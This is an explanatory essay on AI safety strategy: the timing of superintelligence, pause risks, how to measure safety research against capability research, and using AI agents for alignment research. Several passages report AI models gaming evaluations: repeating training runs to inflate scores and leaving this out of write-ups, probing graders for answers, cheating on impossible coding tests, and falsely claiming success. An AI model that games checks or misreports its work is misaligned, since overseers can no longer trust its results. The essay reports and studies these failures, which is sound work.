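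The seven values average 50%, and research has reduced that average to 40% by the first test. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%. The tests cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but several fails in a row strongly suggest a very dangerous system. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy still involves a short delay, with an earlier launch if the system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. He notes that tests are valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. He also assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail, which would not be true of a system that could recognise the tests.

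### How a pause can backfire

Nobody can set the launch date, although all of these calculations assume that somebody can. Bostrom also lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse.

Several risks concern public trust. People who live through a pause that comes too early may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If campaigners' call for a pause is ignored and no disaster follows, people will take their next warning less seriously. A campaign could also radicalise some of its supporters, or lead AI companies to unite against their critics and sideline their own safety researchers.

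During a pause, development might also continue in secret or in countries that care less about safety. A national security exemption would push it towards the military, where there is less public oversight. Governments that hear how important the technology is may race harder for it, and those that sign an agreement may cheat or accuse each other of cheating. Badly written rules would produce paperwork without reducing the danger.

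Bostrom also worries about wider effects. A pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. It would prolong the time people face the dangers of existing AI, and other dangers, without better AI to help. Enforcing it might require a system of control that outlasts its purpose. A short pause could also become permanent, because each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge could find the same reasons to put it off again. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always decides to get in a little later.

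The remaining danger is an overhang, meaning unused hardware or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If the computing power available to developers doubles every six months, they will have 16 times as much after a two-year pause in training. A developer who used it all at once would skip the intermediate models that people could have learned from. In the extreme case, hardware improves so much during the pause that people could run a dangerous model on a home computer, where no government could control it.

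Gan shows that the same growth can help if developers use it differently. Suppose a company normally spends half its computing power on capability research. After a year's pause it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original schedule, one year late, with only an eighth of the new total. It can then spend much of the rest on safety research. This prevents a jump, but only if somebody makes the company keep to the old schedule when it could go faster.

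How much a pause achieves also depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more of the dangers he lists, and a worldwide ban would be the most likely to become permanent. A leader pausing alone, however, may not have enough time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an 18-month period of rapid AI progress, in which a leader can pause for at most 12 months before its rival overtakes it, and the probability of catastrophe is still 29%. If both sides pause and comply, the probability falls to 6.7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the agreement holds, which Bostrom doubts.

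### Counting future generations

Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) reached a very different conclusion by counting everyone who might ever live. He argued that a civilisation with advanced technology could spread through space and support an enormous number of happy lives, so every year of delay loses a huge number of them. But extinction would lose all of them, whereas a delay loses only a tiny share. If the future could last a billion years, for example, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, so the delay would be worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

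On this view, which he calls impersonal, individual deaths no longer decide how long to wait, because new people replace those who die. The main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and otherwise tends to raise it. The other risks include engineered diseases and advanced nanotechnology, which a superintelligence might prevent.

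Replacing the death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes adapts the balance rule to this view. Suppose that chance is 0.1% and the catastrophe probability starts at 50%. With k at 0.1, people should wait 39 years, compared with 9.5 under the person-affecting calculation. With k at 0.01, they should wait 170 years instead of launching at once. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes were 1%, the waits would fall to 17 years and zero. So a person who cares about future generations can still favour speed, but only if they think the risk of extinction from other causes is very high.

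Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. One reader of the 2026 paper tested a compromise in which people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 50% starting risk and k at 0.1, even this modest concern for the future roughly doubles Bostrom's answer, from a wait of 9.5 years to 20, and reduces the probability of catastrophe at launch from 19% to 7%.

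### Objections to the paper

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, regards Bostrom's paper as reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that Bostrom helped found the school of thought that puts great weight on future people, but leaves them out of this paper. He calls the sentence announcing this restriction a "deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom argue for speed and, when somebody objects, reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström wants Bostrom to take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first, since misaligned superintelligence may arrive before the analysis he postponed.

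Häggström also objects that the calculation measures how long and how well people live but leaves out most of what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He finds no mention of consent either. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a developer should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk.

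Critics made similar points when Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum, and he answered some of them. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would hold all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex position, worth studying separately because ethics is complicated. He also thought it describes politics better than the impersonal view does, since governments spend far more on the present population than on preventing harm to distant generations. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. That reply is convincing, and the compromise calculation shows how much depends on this difference.

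Another commenter complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes and gives the decision to a planner. Bostrom answered that the outcome will probably not come from a morally ideal or fully legitimate process, so the useful question is how people might influence it at the margin. This explains why he studied timing, but it does not answer Häggström's demand for consent. The same commenter predicted that people would quote the slogan and the surgery comparison without the restrictions, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted his abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract mentions a "person-affecting stance" but does not explain that this excludes future generations.

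Another objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people to give the other 3% 1,400 years of life scores slightly better than leaving everyone alone, because 3% of 1,400 is 42 years and the average person now has 40 left. Most people would find this bargain monstrous. The calculation doesn't account for fairness, because the average would be the same if everyone had an equal 3% chance of surviving.

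Other commenters thought the paper leaves out important outcomes. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than death. Ageing research or cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to wait longer, but he noted that almost nobody signs up for cryonics and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly. He hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed up that medicine, and counted this as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

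Bostrom had planned to work out the best timing from the impersonal view as well. He set that part aside because the paper was already long, and told readers it might never get done.

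## Measuring how far safety research lags behind capability research

Bostrom's timing formula depends heavily on k, the speed at which safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe, and nobody has measured k. People who want to know whether safety research is keeping up therefore usually count the papers, researchers, money and computing power that go into it. In November 2026 an outside group estimated how much faster one company's capability research had become, but there is no comparable estimate for safety research.

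### Papers, researchers and money

Papers are the easiest research output to count. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI papers concerned safety. It used software to sort papers by topic, so the figure depends on which papers the software classifies as safety research. A broad definition includes work on making image classifiers more reliable, which has little to do with controlling a superintelligence.

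The count also misses research that companies keep to themselves, and they have more reason to hide a better training method than a better safety test. Suppose researchers publish half of all safety work but only a tenth of capability work. If 2 in every 100 published papers are about safety, there are 4 pieces of safety work for every 980 on capability, and the true share is about 0.4%.

Headcounts avoid this problem. McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. He listed the organisations in the field and estimated the staff of each, which can easily miss academics and company employees who spend only part of their time on safety. Such counts also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, for example, has since moved some staff to safety work.

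The number of people who work on capability is harder to estimate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, guessed in 2023 that there were 100,000 capability researchers and 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of more than 300 to one. But few of those 100,000 can have worked on frontier models, so the ratio among people whose work could lead directly to a superintelligence is probably much lower.

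Comparisons of spending have a similar problem. Open Philanthropy, for years the largest charitable funder of AI safety, gave the field just under $50 million in 2023. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You finds that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $50 million every 11 hours. However, Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, and the charitable figure leaves out what companies spend on safety themselves. If half of Anthropic's spending went on research, and 6% of that half on safety, its safety researchers would be using about $1.2 billion of computing power a year, about 24 times what Open Philanthropy gave in 2023.

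### Computing power

The 6% in that calculation is Anthropic's own estimate, though the half is invented. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, and gives a snapshot of the company's own. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12%.

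This is probably the most useful of the four counts, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas on large models. But it covers only one week at one company, and no outsider has confirmed it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

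Measuring the lag also requires deciding what counts as safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips and publish the totals, and it needs a separate supplement to explain where capability research ends.

Safety's share of research can also rise whether or not capability research slows. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and gives 50 to customers, 47 to capability research and 3 to safety, so that safety gets 6% of the research total. The company can double the amount for safety by taking 3 units from customers or 3 from capability research. Safety's share rises to 11% in the first case and 12% in the second, but only the second slows capability research.

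*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how to divide computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. In one scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if development goes at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts this to 51%. The best rule tested that also takes some from capability research gives a result within one percentage point of that. So extra computing power for safety could help a great deal even without a slowdown, though a 51% risk is still enormous.

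### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023, OpenAI promised far more than 6% when it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, was to solve the main technical problems of controlling a superintelligence within four years.

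The promise lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to new products. *Fortune* reported the same month that, according to people familiar with the team, it had never received close to the promised fifth, and OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

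OpenAI could have kept its promise to give safety a fifth of its computing power and still ended up giving it a tiny share, because the promise applied only to the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Josh You puts the growth in OpenAI's spending on computing power at threefold a year. If the computing power itself grew that fast, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

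OpenAI's new safety monitoring increases its use of computing power by about 20%, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The 20% promised in 2023 was for research into controlling systems that did not exist yet. Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving today and may give researchers examples to study, but a company could spend heavily on it without making any progress on that research.

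### How fast capability research is moving

Capability research is easier to measure by its results because developers already test what their models can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out whether AI is speeding up that research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use.

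Bot Mutiny sets out the main calculation, which uses an index Anthropic keeps to summarise how its models, including unreleased ones, score on many benchmarks. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

When METR analysed the data in other ways, it got figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the old rate, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change of pace.

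METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. The published argument is therefore weaker than the one METR relied on, and readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

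Two critics offer other explanations. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that computing power for experiments is different from computing power for training. He uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double progress with labour alone. If a company also doubles its computing power for experiments, doubling its researchers' productivity is enough. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for them, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

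*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with posts still being added in late 2026) suggests that AI help may not be the cause at all. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain this. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so METR may have measured the effect of Anthropic later making the same change in training. This would also fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together. The public data do not settle the question, though the redacted evidence might.

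If METR is right about the cause, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates this effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reasons that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods must be improving 2 to 3 times faster. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, discovering methods 2 to 3 times faster requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings her rough estimate to 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

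A tenfold increase in labour would make the headcounts above badly misleading. A hundred capability researchers with this help would do the work of a thousand without it, but would still be counted as a hundred.

### Why AI can speed up research it cannot do alone

A month before METR's report, Epoch AI published a test that seems to contradict it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how researchers asked two AI models to invent a method of improving an AI model after its main training. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the recent paper on this method. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI training chips and no internet access.

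OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when the researchers compared training runs of similar length. Without that adjustment the figure was 35%, which is generous because Sol's method made training much slower. Sol's small gain also seems to have come from copying existing methods. The technique that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their success. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by chance. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Two newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still did not match the original result. So part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea, as well as having one.

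The two findings are compatible because METR measured what people and AI achieve together, while Epoch AI measured what AI achieves on its own. Suppose that writing code and running experiments take 60% of a research project's time, and thinking of ideas and judging results take the other 40%. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the second, the project takes 46% as long, so research goes more than twice as fast even though AI contributes no ideas.

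Bot Mutiny reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* distinguishes these tasks, where a program can easily check success, from research where somebody has to judge what is worth finding out. Its two case studies provide early evidence that AI agents make progress on the checkable tasks but cannot yet do open-ended research.

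Epoch AI tested one invention with a few models, so the result is weak evidence about research in general. The models were also several months old by November. A later model could fail the same test and still speed up capability research further by doing more of the routine work.

### When the two kinds of research speed up differently

When AI speeds up capability research, the effect on control depends mainly on how much it also speeds up safety research. Suppose that, without help from AI, safety researchers need 6 more years to solve the control problem and capability researchers need 8 more years to build a superintelligence. The control problem would then be solved 2 years before superintelligence arrives. If AI makes capability research 2 times as fast and safety research only 1.3 times as fast, capability research takes 8/2 = 4 years and safety research takes 6/1.3 ≈ 4.6 years. The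 control problem would then be solved about 7 months after superintelligence arrives.

In general, safety research finishes first only if

(speed-up of safety research) / (speed-up of capability research) > 6/8

With capability research going twice as fast, safety research has to go at least 1.5 times as fast. The result is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. The table keeps the speed-up of safety research at 1.3 and uses four values for capability research that lie within the range METR considers plausible:

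| Speed-up of capability research | Capability research finishes after | Safety research finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5.7 years | 13 months early |
| 1.5 | 5.3 years | 9 months early |
| 2 | 4.0 years | 7 months late |
| 2.8 | 2.9 years | 21 months late |

Values within the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore lead to outcomes ranging from a comfortable lead for safety to a serious delay, even though the example fixes every other number. The example also keeps both speed-ups constant. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If capability research keeps getting faster and safety research does not, the delay will be longer than the table suggests.

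The figure of 1.3 for safety research is an assumption, and the true figure could be lower or higher. Much safety research involves questions whose answers a program can't score, and the exaggerated write-ups in Epoch AI's test suggest that people would have to check AI's answers carefully. But some safety research needs little computing power, so it might gain more from extra labour than capability research does. How much developers can use AI for safety research will affect which kinds of research they should speed up.

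### Why the counts do not show how near a solution is

The least certain number in the example is the 6 years of safety work. If the control problem needs 9 years of unaided work, safety research finishes almost 3 years late at the same speeds. Counting papers or researchers does not show which figure is right, because it measures how much effort people are making, and nobody knows how much the problem requires.

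More effort does not reliably mean faster progress either. Suppose 600 researchers reduce the probability of catastrophe at a rate of k = 0.1 per year, and the field doubles to 1,200. If the new researchers are as useful as the old ones and can work on separate questions, k rises to 0.2, and a 50% risk falls to about 7% in ten years. If they mostly repeat each other's work or have to wait for the same few results, k might rise only to 0.11, and the risk falls to about 17% over the same period.

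Some of the most valuable safety research makes the problem look further from a solution. If a team shows that a popular alignment method fails on more capable models, it has learned something important, but the field has one fewer method. A paper reporting that failure still adds as much to a count of papers as one reporting a solution.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) states its first goal as an outcome, that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". But models that hide their faults can make progress towards that goal look better than it is. Capability researchers have less of this problem, because they can test whether a model can write a working program by running what it produces.

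## Choosing which research to speed up, hold back or keep private

Bostrom proposes closing the gap between safety and capability research through differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. For superintelligence, the protective technology is a working method of control. Companies, governments and charities can fund more safety research, use AI systems to do some of it, postpone dangerous research, or keep its results private.

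### The order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom (*Existential Risks*, 2002) proposed the strategy because he doubted that bans would hold. If a technology promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories, somebody will probably build it despite a ban. A ban that is sometimes broken is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation might be fatal with self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere. Governments can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective gear, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

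The practice is much older than the name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests that the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period, may have been among the first to try it. They taught defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

In 2002, and again in a 2003 paper, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. His 2014 book keeps that order but says a method for controlling superintelligence should come before both. In Betz's reconstruction, the book's principle for choosing which technologies to speed up or hold back applies most strongly to those that raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

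Speeding up one technology can also speed up another. Bostrom's main example in the book is whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain into software. An emulation might be safer than an artificial mind because it would start with human motives. But research towards it would show how parts of the brain work, and somebody could use that knowledge to build a brain-inspired AI that nobody understands well. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if emulation comes first, 30% if ordinary AI does, and 50% if brain-inspired AI does. If a push for emulation has only a 30% chance of producing it first, and otherwise produces brain-inspired AI, the overall risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%. The push would then be worse than doing nothing, if ordinary AI would otherwise come first with its 30% risk.

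Making people more intelligent, for instance with drugs or genetic selection, poses a similar problem. As Betz explains, the book argues that more intelligent researchers would be better at solving the control problem but would also reach superintelligence sooner. AI research assistants now present the same trade-off.

### If it will be built anyway

A common objection, which Bostrom describes in his book, is that blocking research is futile. If a technology is feasible, the argument goes, someone will develop it no matter what any one policymaker thinks of the risks, and the more powerful the technology, the more certain this is.

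Even if this is true, the order in which technologies arrive still matters. If a new kind of weapon arrives in 2030 and the defence against it in 2033, and each unprotected year carries a 4% chance of disaster, the total risk is about 11.5%. Using extra funding to bring the defence forward to 2031, or delaying the weapon until 2032, would reduce the risk to 4%. Both technologies would still arrive, and neither option requires a ban.

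The premise is also doubtful. Public opposition has probably stopped or greatly delayed some commercially promising kinds of nuclear technology without a law against each one. It slowed the whole field, and engineers never explored many possible designs.

Expanding safety research is usually easier than slowing capability research, because the safety field is so small. Moving 300 people from capability to safety would increase the number of technical safety researchers by half, by McAleese's count of 600. It would remove only 0.3% of capability researchers, by Aschenbrenner's guess of 100,000, or 6% if only 5,000 of them work close to the frontier.

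However, slowing capability research has another benefit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that in a race, safety researchers have less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before the next level arrives. If a new generation of models appears every 12 months instead of every 6, they have twice as long to study each one. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety research, so a slower race could leave more of both for it.

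### Safety research that makes AI more capable

More money for safety research may not increase safety's lead over capability, because some research meant to improve safety also improves capability, an effect called spillover. A project that brings a solution to the control problem forward by 12 months and superintelligence forward by 3 gains 9 months for safety. If it brings superintelligence forward by 15 months instead, safety loses 3 months.

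The best-known case is training from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, wanted to teach a machine goals that nobody can write down precisely. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the robot was trained to score well with that model. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

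OpenAI later used the method to train language models to follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same kind of training and set off a rush of investment in AI, so safety research had helped to make a product that sped up the race.

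Christiano argued in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had only a small effect on the pace of AI. He reasoned that companies wanted useful models and would soon have found another way to make them, and that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang. He was right that only the time gained counts as spillover. If companies would have found an equally good method six months later, the spillover is six months, regardless of how many people use ChatGPT. But nobody can observe what would have happened without RLHF, so the size of the effect remains a guess.

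In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurement by testing whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks. If they do, a company can train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

The researchers began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the scores on the same scale and calculated the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means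 more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better answers about long texts, a test used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better at recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions repeated | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 78.7% |
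| Discrim-Eval | More equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| GCG | Better resistance to automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. Small changes in a test can greatly change the correlation. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, also rewards correct answers and had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure of the same skill that leaves out correctness had a correlation of only 20.1%.

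These figures show which benchmarks can mislead, but they do not measure spillover. A high correlation means that more capable models score better on a test, but work on the test may not make models more capable. The correlation could even be good news, because the problem may disappear as models improve. Safety researchers could then work on something else, as Ren and colleagues recommend. They also call alignment theory "counterproductive" as a guide to research, which goes further than their data, since scores from 2024 models cannot show whether a much more capable model would hide its goals.

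Measuring spillover requires applying a safety method to a model and checking how its capability changes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a recent review of failures in AI agents, comes closer to this. It found that safety and capability improved only partly together. Training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would be expected to. This suggests that researchers can improve at least some kinds of safety separately from capability. However, a safety method that doesn't change a model's test scores can still have spillover if it leads customers to trust the model with more work.

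Spillover also affects how regulators should set a minimum share of computing power for safety. In Gan's model of how a company divides its computing power, a regulator loses little by fixing a constant share before knowing how safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. Gan also asks whether the computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new models unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new model, but customers wait longer for better services. Taking it from capability research causes the smaller loss once that research uses more than about 64% of the computing power. According to one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power goes to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures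 the safety share should come from capability research.

### Getting AI to do the research

AI assistance could change the balance more than any likely increase in funding. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave nine Claude agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People will face the same problem if they have to supervise a machine more intelligent than themselves.

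The agents had to train the strong model using the weak model's often mistaken judgements about which of two chat answers was better. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the models it closed:

(accuracy of the trained model − accuracy of the weak teacher) / (accuracy with correct answers − accuracy of the weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75 because it closes three-quarters of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

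The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another good one failed on programming. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on a full-sized Claude model with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents had worked with small models, and some of their ideas depended on peculiarities of those models and the data.

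The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could submit its answers, change one, resubmit, and learn the correct answer from whether the score rose. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak teacher's judgement irrelevant.

A larger experiment had stricter controls. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents work on ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model, and shared the result with the others. The researchers scored the agents on three to five benchmarks, using an average that falls to zero if any benchmark fails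 to improve. They hid another benchmark from the agents and had a separate AI monitor check the agents' code for rule-breaking.

The best method improved the hidden score for all ten faults. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), reports how much of the gap to a perfect score the best methods closed on the visible benchmarks. The figures range from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success. For deception, the figure is 82%. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another test, an agent used about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's scores on the ten faults.

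For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for every fault, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

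Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, so the safety gains did not come with a large loss of capability. Spillover is still possible, because the check would not have rejected a method that made a model more capable.

These results make it plausible that AI can speed up safety research a great deal, but only the parts with a score. The previous section's example had capability research going twice as fast, and safety research needed to go at least 1.5 times as fast to finish first. If agents do a share c of safety work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the overall speed is

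1 / (1 − 0.9c)

times the original. With c at 25%, safety research goes 1.3 times as fast, which is too slow. It reaches 1.5 when c is about 37%. What matters is therefore how much of safety research agents can do without a person having to judge every result.

### Checking work that nobody can grade

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that much of the most important work cannot be scored. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. They argue that even if the agents don't try to sabotage the work, the plan could end with people launching a dangerous system that they believe is safe.

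Alignment researchers cannot give an advanced system the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People then have to judge what the results imply about the advanced system, and they may be consistently wrong. If developers train AI agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people do not notice.

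Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model being tested can infer what the researchers are testing for. Some failures are less subtle. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

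Combining many results can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If five tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If half of each test's misses come from a flaw that all five share, the chance is about 1 in 10. Agents that are copies of the same model are especially likely to share flaws, so a thousand of their studies may be worth much less than they seem.

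*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers have to show what a system will not do, even under pressure, so the 0.1% of cases that failed matter more than a benchmark score of 99.9%. By that standard, closing 82% of the gap on deception is useful progress but does not solve the problem.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train agents on research that people can check and hope the skills carry over to research they cannot check. Or they could break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Neither approach yet solves the problem of shared errors. Checking also takes time. If agents do half of the field's safety work ten times as fast, the field moves 1.8 times as fast overall. If people then spend half as long checking that work as they would have spent doing it, the overall figure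 falls to 1.25.

So far, AI assistance probably favours capability research, because more of its results are easy to score. Safety researchers can reduce this disadvantage by building better tests, which Wen and colleagues consider the main bottleneck, and by leaving easily scored work to agents so that people have more time for the rest.

### When scientists have held back

Scientists have sometimes agreed to postpone dangerous research. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give human gut bacteria DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

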